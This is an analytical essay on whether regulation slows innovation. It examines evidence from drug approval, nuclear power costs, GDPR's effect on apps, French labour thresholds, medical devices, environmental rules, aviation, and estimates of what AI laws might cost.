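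Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different problem, companies selling minor variants of old drugs at high prices and exaggerating what they could do. The amendments required proof that a drug was effective, removed the deadline for the FDA's decision, and gave the agency control over clinical trials. Thalidomide is therefore strong evidence for checking safety before sale and supervising experiments on patients. It is much weaker evidence for requiring proof of effectiveness, the part of the law critics most want to repeal.

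### Peltzman's comparison

Peltzman studied how the amendments affected the supply of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 "new chemical entities" (drugs consisting of a single compound nobody had marketed before) a year between 1951 and 1962, and 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To check whether the number would have fallen anyway, Peltzman built a statistical model in which companies develop more drugs when sales of medicines and doctors' services grow, and fewer when many drugs are already available. He fitted it to the years 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict later years. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the whole shortfall of about 25 a year to the amendments.

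He also compared the United States with Britain. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many between 1966 and 1971.

Losing 25 new drugs a year would not matter if those drugs didn't work. Peltzman assumed that doctors and patients learn from experience whether a drug works. If companies had often fooled them before 1962, demand for new drugs should have dropped as they found out, and it should have dropped less after 1962, when the FDA was screening out ineffective drugs. He compared each drug's market share and price one year after its launch with the same figures four years after. Neither changed much, before the law or after it.

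He then valued the missing drugs by estimating consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. Someone willing to pay $5 for a prescription that costs $3 gains a surplus of $2. After subtracting the money people no longer wasted on ineffective drugs, Peltzman put the net loss at about $330 million to $400 million a year, depending on how long a new drug stays useful. That was roughly equal to a 5 to 10 percent tax on all prescriptions.

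The economist Milton Friedman publicised the findings in *Newsweek* in 1973, and libertarians have cited them ever since, not always accurately. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) describes the net cost as sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented, but the published paper doesn't count illnesses or deaths. Its dollar figure measures what buyers would have paid. Peltzman warned readers not to take the estimates too literally and said they showed orders of magnitude.

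### How well the study holds up

Critics of the study point out that the decline began before the law. Companies introduced 63 new drugs in 1959 but only 27 in the year just before the amendments, and whatever caused that fall may have kept reducing the number after the law passed. Peltzman answered that his model explained almost all of the earlier fall and predicted a recovery. But he had fitted the model to those same years, using only 15 annual observations, so its success at explaining them is weaker evidence than it seems. The British comparison is better evidence because companies in both countries could draw on the same science, and Britain had also tightened its safety checks after thalidomide. However, the comparison can't show which part of the American law caused the harm, since Congress changed the standard of proof, the deadline and the rules for trials all at once.

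Some of the missing drugs would not have worked. Peltzman tested this with the drug evaluations that the American Medical Association (AMA) published for doctors. He classed a drug as doubtful if the AMA suggested that it might be ineffective or that a cheaper drug would do as well. By this measure, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 were doubtful, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964 to 1970. Peltzman gave the difference little weight, partly because it was not statistically significant by the usual standard. He seems to have discounted it too quickly, since a fall from 20 percent to 10 percent is about what Kefauver would have hoped for.

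It still doesn't justify the amendments. If the drugs the AMA evaluated were typical, the number of new drugs without such doubts fell from about 33 a year to about 15, while doubtful ones fell from about 8 to between 1 and 2. If the law caused the whole decline, it kept nearly three good drugs from patients for every doubtful one it stopped.

The dollar estimate depends on the assumption that doctors learn quickly, and this is harder to defend. Many patients recover without treatment, and a doctor who sees a few dozen cases can easily credit the wrong thing. If doctors stay mistaken for years, steady sales don't show that a drug works. Peltzman's data contain evidence on both sides:

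- The doubtful drugs from before 1962 lost an average of 12.9 percent of their market share each year, so doctors were learning something. But at that rate a doubtful drug would still have about two-thirds of its first-year share in its fourth year.
- Many large hospitals had committees of specialists to choose their drugs. A year after launch, the new drugs of 1960 to 1962 had 5.6 percent of hospital sales in their categories and 14.0 percent of sales elsewhere. Three years later the hospital figure had risen to 11.8 percent and the other was 13.6 percent. The specialists had come round to the ordinary doctors' opinion, which suggests that most of these drugs were worth buying.

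The paper also leaves out safety. Peltzman addressed safety in a longer study. According to Reason, that study included the benefit of preventing a disaster like thalidomide through two more years of testing.

Peltzman's finding that the law sharply reduced the number of new drugs is therefore better supported than his estimate of what the reduction cost. Later critics sometimes blame the law for more than he did. A Cato Institute article on the "drug lag" reports that developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. Peltzman thought the amendments had doubled the cost, but he also found that before 1960 it had already been rising by almost 15 percent a year after inflation. If that trend had continued, it alone would have made drugs about seven times as expensive to develop by 1976.

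### Faster reviews after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 was meant to speed up drug reviews. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, and in return the FDA promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. By 2008 the target was to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* gives the average review time as 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001.

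Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the effects of this act and its renewals. They calculated that patients gained the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They called the loss figure an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to faster review and assumes that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. They estimated the total gain to patients and companies at $14 billion to $31 billion.

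In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues found a cost that such totals can hide. They compared drugs the FDA had approved just before a deadline with other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved just before a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

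Those percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few reclassified cases could change the result noticeably. A drug with a black box warning may also do much more good than harm. When Carpenter and his colleagues extended their work in 2012, *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, disputed the new results. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also answered the 2008 study.

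Even if Carpenter is right, his finding doesn't contradict the estimate of Philipson and his colleagues. Reviewers who rush to meet a deadline may make more mistakes, while patients as a whole still gain from faster reviews. By 2008 the fees also paid for about half of the agency's spending on new drug reviews, so some of the speed could have come from more reviewers rather than less careful work. That would be a reason to hire more reviewers or loosen the deadlines before returning to reviews that take almost three years.

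The painkiller Vioxx is a more serious problem for the optimistic estimate. Merck introduced it in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004 because it caused heart attacks. Philipson and his colleagues attributed 1,349 deaths to the drug, based on reports of side effects that patients, doctors and companies send to the FDA. But heart attacks are common, so a doctor who sees one has little reason to suspect a painkiller. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues instead compared the medical records of patients on Vioxx with those of patients on similar drugs. They estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks in the United States. If 44 percent were fatal, as they thought, about 39,000 to 62,000 people died. At 16 years of life lost per death, the average in the optimistic calculation, Vioxx alone took more than 600,000 years of life, at least twice the largest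 estimate of what faster review had saved.

Another FDA official dismissed Graham's estimate of the deaths as the product of a mathematical model and its assumptions. It is unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, and if it wouldn't have, those deaths don't count against the user fees. But the case shows that bad approvals, like delayed ones, can cause deaths that go unnoticed, and that one rare mistake with a popular drug could wipe out the gains from years of good decisions.

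### How strict should a trial be?

Drug trials compare patients who get a drug with patients who don't, and a useless drug will sometimes look effective by chance. The usual standard allows a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial. Statisticians apply that standard to both fatal cancers and minor complaints, although approving a useless drug and rejecting an effective one have very different consequences for patients.

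Montazerhodjat and Lo, in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, a working paper from 2015, calculated what the standard should be for different diseases. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, published a later version of the analysis. Their method is Bayesian, which here means that they start with a probability that the drug works and choose the trial with the lowest expected harm. In a simplified form, the quantity to minimise is

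expected harm = (1 − p) × α × H + p × β × L

where p is the probability that the drug works, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and H is the harm from selling a useless drug. β is the chance that a working drug fails the trial, and L is the harm from losing it. The economists based the relative sizes of H and L on US data about how much death and disability each disease causes.

They found that the best value of α was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, so the usual standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, the best value was 1.2 percent, so the usual standard was too lax.

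A made-up trial shows what such a change involves. Suppose that the trial is large enough to recognise 80 of every 100 working drugs when α is 2.5 percent. If its size stays the same and only α changes, the results are roughly these:

| Chance that a useless drug passes (α) | Useless drugs approved, per 100 tested | Working drugs rejected, per 100 tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1 | 29 |
| 2.5% | 2 or 3 | 20 |
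| 27.9% | 28 | 1 |

Going from 2.5 to 27.9 percent lets through about 25 more useless drugs and about 19 more working ones. If half of all tested drugs work, the change is worthwhile as long as losing a working drug does at least 1.4 times as much harm as selling a useless one. For a patient with a few months to live, losing a working drug plausibly does much more harm than that. A patient with prostate cancer often has years to live and other treatments available, so a useless drug with bad side effects does that patient more harm, and a missed drug does less.

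This is the most useful answer to whether the FDA is too strict, because it varies by disease. One weakness is that p may depend on α. If passing a trial gets easier, companies have more reason to test drugs they don't believe in. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models a company that pays for a trial and earns a reward if the FDA approves the drug. It assumes the final stage of trials costs $50 million, which it describes as conservative. With a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial, a company would pay to test a drug it knew to be useless only if it expected approval to bring in at least $2 billion. With a 27.9 percent chance, about $180 million would be enough.

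The real danger is probably smaller than that suggests. The model leaves out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation and insurers' refusal to pay, all of which discourage bad drugs. In one case the paper examines, its analysis suggests that the FDA should loosen its standard. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends this approach to companies that differ in wealth and willingness to take risks, and again finds that the quality of approved drugs depends on financial incentives as well as statistics. A regulator that adopted looser standards for deadly diseases would therefore have to watch for changes in the drugs that companies submit.

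### Covid-19 vaccines and newer proposals

Critics of the FDA point to the Covid-19 vaccines as proof that it can move quickly when it wants to. The agency authorised the first in less than a year, whereas most vaccines had taken much longer. *Peltzman Revisited*, which updates the 1973 analysis, finds that accelerated approval had "unprecedented net benefits". Some critics think the FDA still authorised the vaccines too slowly, because thousands of people were dying every day while it waited for evidence and then for its advisers to meet.

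But the vaccines were tested in trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, so they don't show that a country can do without proof of effectiveness. The companies saved time by running stages of the work in parallel and by making doses, which governments had promised to buy, before they knew the results. The trials also found real differences between vaccines, and the German company CureVac gave up on its first Covid-19 vaccine after it did poorly in a large trial. The episode shows that much of the usual delay comes from waiting between steps, and that society can pay to avoid it when the disease is bad enough.

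Tabarrok has a more radical argument, which Marginal Revolution summarises from an article in *Forbes*. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for others without proof that it works for those. Tabarrok thinks this off-label prescribing does more good than harm, and that it makes little sense to demand years of expensive tests for a drug's first use and none for its second. Off-label prescribing is good evidence that doctors can sometimes judge effectiveness without the FDA. It is weaker evidence about drugs that have never passed any test, because an off-label drug already has safety data and has been shown to treat at least one disease.

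Others would let Americans rely on foreign regulators. Econlib's *Make Drug Approval Easier* supports the economist Daniel Klein's proposal that the FDA automatically approve any drug approved in at least one of about 15 fairly rich countries. Britain has adopted a milder version. Marginal Revolution reports that it guarantees a decision within 67 days on drugs that the European Union has approved. Recognising foreign approvals would save patients from waiting for a second agency to review the same evidence. The risk is that the most lenient country on the list would set the standard. Canada licensed thalidomide in 1961, so a rule that accepted a single foreign approval could have let it into the United States. Requiring two approvals, as a New Zealand party proposed, would reduce that risk, and regulators are much stricter now than in 1961.

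Recent figures don't show whether the FDA has become too slow again. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *2025 Data Highlights FDA Failures* reports that the agency approved 46 new drugs in 2025, about the average of the last five years, while the number of experimental drugs in trials rose from around 11,000 a year before the pandemic to more than 14,000. The group infers that the FDA is holding drugs back. But trials take years, so many of the additional drugs could not have been ready for a decision by 2025, and others may not work.

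The FDA could also learn more from each trial. In 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which can draw on earlier studies and stop as soon as the answer is clear. According to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), companies that use these methods must meet a higher standard when they plan the trial, but they may need fewer patients or less time. Unlike looser standards, more efficient trials can bring good drugs to patients sooner without letting through more bad ones.

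### What carries over to other technologies

A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the harm stops growing when the company withdraws it. There are exceptions, since thalidomide injured children who had no say, and overusing antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. But even Vioxx, which may have killed tens of thousands, stopped causing new heart attacks once patients stopped taking it. Economists can therefore put an upper limit on the damage and compare it with the benefit of getting drugs sooner. Nobody can be sure of such a limit for a product that harms bystanders and keeps spreading after its maker stops selling it.

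The expected-harm calculation also applies to such a product, but gives a different answer. If H is thousands of times larger than L, a regulator should accept a great many delays to avoid one bad approval. Evidence that the FDA has been too strict with cancer drugs is therefore not evidence that a government would be too strict with, for example, a modified virus that can spread from person to person. It does count against applying the same caution to everything, including the many new products that can hurt only their users.

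Drug regulators can also usually learn from a randomised trial whether a drug works, even if the trial takes years and misses rare side effects. Regulators in other fields may have no comparable test. Without one, a government that requires prior approval may impose the delays that Peltzman measured and learn very little.

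## Has regulation slowed other technologies?

Thierer blames regulators for the decline of nuclear power, and critics of Europe's privacy law say it kept developers from making some apps. Such claims are hard to check because other things usually changed around the same time as the rules. The most convincing studies compare firms or products that a rule covered with similar ones that it didn't. Researchers have made such comparisons for French labour law and American medical devices, but not for nuclear power or privacy.

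### Why nuclear plants became so expensive

Most products get cheaper as companies make more of them, but American nuclear plants got more expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) covers 107 plants and estimates that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even among plants of the same design. In three of the four standard designs studied, the first plant was the cheapest.

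Costs did not climb like this everywhere, as they should have if the technology itself were to blame. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) collected figures for 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all reactors ever built. They found much milder increases in many countries, and falling costs in some countries and periods. They concluded that nuclear power has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

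Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected to nearly every step of the analysis by Lovering and her colleagues. The analysis used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, and a plant that takes ten years to build runs up a great deal of interest. Its French figures omitted €10 billion of engineering work and other expenses. Many of the falling costs came from small demonstration reactors of the 1950s and 1960s, which had little in common with later plants. In the modern era, costs fell only in South Korea, where the figures came from the national nuclear utility and no independent auditor had checked them.

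The reply is persuasive about falling costs, which seem to have been rare, but it does much less to explain why costs rose so much faster in the United States than in some other countries. Leaving out interest also hides the harm that regulators do when they delay a plant, so including it would not necessarily help the regulators' defenders. But regulation is not the only difference between countries. Some have a single utility that builds the same design repeatedly, while dozens of American utilities each ordered a few plants.

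Eash-Gates and colleagues compared the 1976 and 1987 entries in a government database that listed 61 kinds of cost for one standard American plant. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase in cost. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster innovation, treats this as a sign of growing regulation, since a plant with more rules to satisfy needs more engineers and managers. In 1988 the people who compiled the database also blamed regulation, at least partly. They cited the spread of safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, and managers preoccupied with inspections, but they did not measure how much each had added.

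To get closer to a measurement, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied one part of the plant, the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. In simplified form, they calculated its cost by adding up, for each material,

cost = volume × (material price + hourly wage ÷ volume installed per hour)

The formula separates changes in design, which alter the volume, from changes in how fast people work. Between 1976 and 1987 the design stayed the same, but workers' hourly installation rates fell by about 40 percent for steel and about 50 percent for concrete. After 1987 the main cause was a new design that could cool the reactor without relying on operators but needed a separate steel vessel five times as thick as the old lining.

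The researchers then attributed about 30 percent of the containment building's cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety inspectors and other safety staff interfering with work on the site. That figure does not measure regulation's share of the rise in the cost of a whole nuclear plant, because the building's materials and labour made up only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost in the 1970s and 1980s. It also leaves out indirect effects of safety rules, such as design changes that companies made partly for safety.

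Much of the lost productivity had ordinary causes. Surveys found that workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials, had too little space, or had to wait for other crews. However, productivity on nuclear sites fell five or six times as fast as in American construction generally. The steepest drop came between 1979 and 1980, just after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. That timing suggests that the regulatory response to the accident caused much of the decline.

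Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, tried to divide the blame more precisely. They compared two plants from the same database that both entered service in 1987. A typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months, while one of the better projects cost $1.46 billion and took 72 months. In their model, rework accounts for 48 percent of the gap once interest is included, and the regulator caused 36 percent of that rework. Multiplying the two makes the regulator's rework about 17 percent of the gap, before counting the interest on any delays it caused. But the 36 percent assumes that the regulator was responsible whenever construction began with an unfinished design, when a utility in a hurry could also be responsible.

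The comparison is more informative than the model. Both plants faced American regulators in the same years, so a rule that raised their costs equally cannot explain why one cost 1.7 times as much as the other. Management seems to have mattered a great deal. Forsyth and colleagues cite a government study in which plants cost 35 percent less when the utility ran the construction itself instead of hiring an outside firm. But the comparison does not measure costs that a rule added to both plants, however large they were.

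Regulation was one major cause of the American cost increase, but nobody knows its share. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that would be expected to blame the regulator, acknowledges that the effects of regulation are hard to separate from those of bad management. It adds that nobody knows whether the rules were worth their cost. Some of the rules followed accidents, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which began when a worker checking for air leaks with a candle ignited the insulation around some cables.

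### The apps that disappeared after GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over the data companies hold about them, limits what companies may do with it without consent, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's annual revenue. It raised costs and threatened income for developers who relied on targeted advertising.

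Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but about 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect. The store soon lost a third of its apps, though these accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage. The economists worried more about the number of new apps, which fell by 47.2 percent.

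How much that fall in new apps matters depends on how well developers can predict success. If they knew which apps would fail, they would drop those and users would lose almost nothing. Halving the number of new apps would halve the number of hits if developers couldn't predict success at all. The share of usage going to new apps fell by 45.3 percent, almost as much as the number of apps, which suggests that developers could predict very little. The number of apps that reached 100,000 installations fell somewhat less, by 40 percent.

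Janßen and colleagues then estimated how easily users could replace a missing app with another one. Their measure, σ, runs from 0, when apps are poor substitutes, to 1, when they are perfect substitutes. They estimated it at 0.361. If 47.2 percent of apps vanish at random, the value of the whole selection to its users falls to roughly

(1 − 0.472)^(1 − 0.361) ≈ 0.67

of what it was. The full calculation gives a long-run loss of 32 percent in consumer surplus, the measure that Peltzman used for drugs. With perfect substitutes the loss would have been zero.

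Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google had removed many of the apps itself. In December 2017 it announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it had also begun removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The first large drop came in late March 2018, almost two months before GDPR took effect, when more than 116,000 apps disappeared from the store in one day. Apple had always removed old apps from its store, which lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the law took effect.

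Janßen and colleagues looked for a group of apps that GDPR had not touched and could not find one, which is a strong objection to blaming the law for the apps that left. Within a year, 42.1 percent of apps made in the EU had left, compared with between 37.7 and 50 percent of those from six distant countries, including Japan and India. The researchers infer that GDPR affected developers everywhere, but these figures would look much the same if GDPR had not been the cause. Apps asking for sensitive information were about twice as likely to leave in the first quarter (29.7 percent against 15.6 percent), but Google was removing some of the same apps for its own reasons.

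The objection is weaker against the finding about new apps, on which the estimate of users' losses depends. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which a clean-up by Google can't explain. But Apple began rejecting apps that companies mass-produced from templates in 2017, which may explain some of the fall. More direct evidence comes from a survey of 650 German developers, of whom one in seven had withdrawn an app because of GDPR and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. GDPR probably reduced the number of new apps, but the estimate of 47 percent is more likely to be too high than too low.

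The measured gain in privacy was small. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts, fell from about 50 percent to about 44 percent. Part of that fall continued an existing trend, and after allowing for it, the economists attributed only 2.3 percentage points to the period after GDPR. These figures don't measure what app makers do with the data they collect, which the law was also meant to regulate. Consumer surplus also leaves out privacy that people benefit from without noticing. Johnson's review of the field, *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, reports that economists have mostly documented harms to firms, along with some improvements in privacy, and that a suitable control group is hard to find. A third of the app market's value would be a lot to lose for a drop of a few percentage points in sensitive requests,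 but both estimates are too uncertain to show whether the law was worthwhile.

### French firms with 49 employees

The effects of French labour law are easier to isolate than those of GDPR because very similar companies face different rules. A company that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council with its own budget, share profits with its staff and follow a stricter procedure for large layoffs, while a company with 49 does not. France has many more companies just below this threshold than just above it, and it is hard to think of a reason other than the law.

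Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen used this threshold to study patents in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023). A firm that invents something useful usually wants to grow. Growth would bring the new duties to a firm with 48 employees, so an invention is worth less to it than to a firm with 30 or 80. Aghion and his colleagues found that the share of firms with patents dips just below the threshold.

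The economists checked whether this might only reflect unambitious managers who like to run companies of that size. They looked at what happened when foreign demand for a firm's kind of product rose for reasons unrelated to the firm. Most firms responded by patenting more, but firms just below the threshold responded much less. This is good evidence that the rules discourage innovation, because the extra demand reached ambitious and unambitious firms alike.

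The estimate for the whole economy comes from a model in which the rules act like a tax of about 2.5 percent on profits and reduce total innovation by about 5.4 percent. The loss consists mostly of small improvements, because a company that expects a major invention to take it from 48 employees to 500 will not give up that invention to avoid a works council.

The 5.4 percent estimate is less certain than the dip at the threshold, because it depends on assumptions about how firms far from the line would behave without the law. Patents are also an imperfect measure, since many small firms improve their products without patenting anything. The study also leaves out what employees gain from profit-sharing and a works council. A legislature that values those benefits could keep the duties but phase them in as a firm grows, so that no single hire would add so much cost.

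### Medical devices that moved to lighter rules

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes. The maker of a Class III device, such as a pacemaker, generally needs clinical evidence that it is safe and effective before selling it. A Class II device usually needs only to resemble one already on the market, and most Class I devices need no review. The agency has moved some types of device to a less strict class. In the working paper *Regulating the Innovators*, the economist Parker Rogers compared these with similar types whose class didn't change.

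After a move, companies produced more patents for that type of device, and better ones by several measures. More firms entered the market, small and inexperienced firms gained the most, and procedures that used the devices became cheaper. Serious injuries and deaths from faulty devices did not measurably increase, and for some types of device they fell. Rogers attributes the fall partly to manufacturers' greater exposure to lawsuits, since full FDA approval had shielded them from many suits.

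This is probably the best single study for the case against prior approval, because it finds a gain in innovation and also looks for harm. Its main weakness is that the FDA chose which devices to move, presumably those it had come to regard as safe, so the result does not show what would happen if it relaxed the rules for all devices. Doctors and manufacturers also fail to report many injuries, and an average can hide a rare disaster. DePuy sold a metal hip implant in the United States under the lighter procedure, without a clinical trial, and recalled it in 2010. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of DePuy's metal hips of this type worldwide, and too many had failed.

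### When rules encourage invention

The business scholar Michael Porter argued in 1991 that strict environmental rules can make companies more competitive. He thought that pollution is often wasted material, so a rule that forces managers to look for waste may save their company money. Economists distinguish a weak version of this Porter hypothesis, in which rules lead to more invention of the kind they reward, from a strong version, in which the savings exceed the cost of complying. The obvious objection to the strong version is that a company shouldn't need a law to make it do something profitable.

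Good evidence supports the weak version. The European Union began charging large plants for carbon emissions in 2005 but exempted smaller ones, so some similar companies were covered and others were not. *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre, 2016) estimates that the scheme increased patents for low-carbon technology by as much as 10 percent among the firms it covered, and finds no sign that those firms cut back on other inventions.

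The form of a rule affects what people invent. David Popp (2003), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, studied the scrubbers that remove sulphur from the smoke of coal plants. While American law required new plants to install scrubbers, inventors made them cheaper to run but did not increase the share of sulphur they removed, because plants gained nothing by removing more than the law required. After Congress let plants buy and sell permits to emit sulphur, each extra tonne removed was worth money, and inventors began to improve removal as well.

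The evidence is weaker for the strong version of Porter's hypothesis. American counties that fail federal air standards have to impose stricter rules on polluting factories. In *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (2012), Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson compared factories in those counties with others and estimated that the rules reduced the productivity of polluting factories by 4.8 percent. Rules on carbon monoxide, however, seemed to raise productivity, especially at oil refineries, so Porter may have been right about some cases. Because cleaner air was a cost for most of these factories, the case for the rules depends on the illness they prevented.

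### Civil aviation

Few industries face stricter safety rules than airlines. In the United States, regulators must approve the design of an aircraft, the factory that builds it, the airline that flies it and the pilots. Yet the number of airline passengers worldwide grew from about 310 million in 1970 to about 4.5 billion in 2019. A passenger's risk of dying also fell, from 1 in 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977 to 1 in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, according to *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024).

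Safety rules may have helped aviation grow, because people avoid a form of transport that frightens them. Early American aircraft companies thought so, and lobbied for the federal safety law of 1926. An airline that neglects safety can also damage its competitors' reputations, so the whole industry has a reason to want a common standard.

Libertarians can claim part of this success. In 1978 Congress stopped regulating American airlines' fares and routes but kept the safety rules, and competition then made flying much cheaper. Strict safety approval also seems to have done more harm to small aircraft than to airliners. Cessna still makes the 172, a four-seat plane it introduced in 1956, and critics blame the expense of certifying new designs, although manufacturers have also blamed lawsuits. Aviation therefore shows that an industry can thrive under strict safety rules when millions of paying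 customers share the cost, but not how much faster it would have grown under lighter rules.

### What AI laws might cost

The best-known estimate for AI comes from *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies. The paper claims that replacing state AI laws with federal law, known as preemption, would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Trevor Wagener, the group's chief economist, argues that conflicting rules would slow the adoption of AI. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131.

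Most of the $600 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Knowledge at Wharton summarises the forecast as a 1.5 percent increase in GDP from AI by 2035. Wagener phases in that increase year by year, which adds about $3.2 trillion of output over the decade. He then multiplies this by 17.3 percent, the usual share of output that the government collects in tax, to get $561 billion.

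But the forecast is of AI's effect, and Wagener credits all of that effect to preemption. His calculation therefore assumes that without preemption AI would add nothing to GDP for ten years. He defends this by saying state laws would push most of the benefits beyond the decade, but he has no measurement of how much such laws slow adoption. If they reduced AI's contribution by a tenth, the same arithmetic would give $56 billion, and if they reduced it by a hundredth, less than $6 billion.

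The other $39 billion comes from cheaper government contracts. Wagener assumes that AI makes its users 15 percent more productive and that preemption raises adoption by 20 percent. He multiplies the two to get a saving of 3 percent on $1.3 trillion of professional services. This calculation is correct only if an additional 20 percent of all the work shifts to AI. If half of the work already used AI, a 20 percent increase in adoption would add ten percentage points, and the saving would be half as large. Contractors would also have to pass all of their savings on to the government.

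Six months earlier Wagener had published a much lower figure in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025).

| Step in the calculation | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Increase in adoption credited to preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Saving on government contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra output over ten years | $1.2 trillion | about $3.2 trillion |
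| Share of that output credited to preemption | all | all |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | up to $269 billion | about $600 billion |

The total more than doubled even though Wagener had become less optimistic about how much AI helps each worker. In May he had used a forecast that AI would add 0.4 percentage points to growth every year, but counted the same $120 billion gain in each of the ten years instead of letting it accumulate. The November version corrects this, which increases the dollar amount that depends on the unsupported assumption about preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the industry was still using the estimate to argue its case a year later, and notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

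Estimates for single states have the same problem. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a Common Sense Institute projection, made before Colorado's AI law took effect, that the law would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs and $7 billion less output. The James Madison Institute (2025), a free-market think tank in Florida, projected that AI regulation would cause annual losses of $38 billion and 54,000 jobs in that state. It based these numbers on assumptions about how much rules would limit the use of AI and how much worker productivity would fall as a result. Neither projection measures a law's actual effect on firms.

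In spring 2023 the Italian privacy regulator, citing GDPR, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians produced about half as much code in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to get around the block. The disruption was short partly because the ban was easy to evade. The study offers little evidence about the effects of a law that leaves the product on sale and requires its maker to test it or write reports.

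The French method could eventually help economists assess laws of that kind. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would cover only developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. If such a rule were expensive, economists should find developers keeping their models just below that threshold. They would have far fewer cases to study than in France, because only a handful of companies train models of that size.

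### Which rules slow innovation most

These studies measure outcomes as different as lost patents and lost apps, so their results can't be used to rank the rules. The clearest evidence is against requiring full approval for products whose dangers regulators already understand. Rogers found more innovation and no measurable loss of safety when the FDA dropped this requirement. Changing the requirements after a company has committed its money seems especially harmful. The owner of a half-built reactor can't move it elsewhere and has to pay interest while workers tear out what they have just installed.

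Uncertainty about what a regulator requires can cause delay even when the standard stays the same. Ariel Dora Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk medical device waited about seven months longer than the companies that followed it. Approvals became faster once the FDA had published guidelines for that kind of device. Explaining a standard to applicants can therefore reduce delay without the added risk to patients that lowering it may bring.

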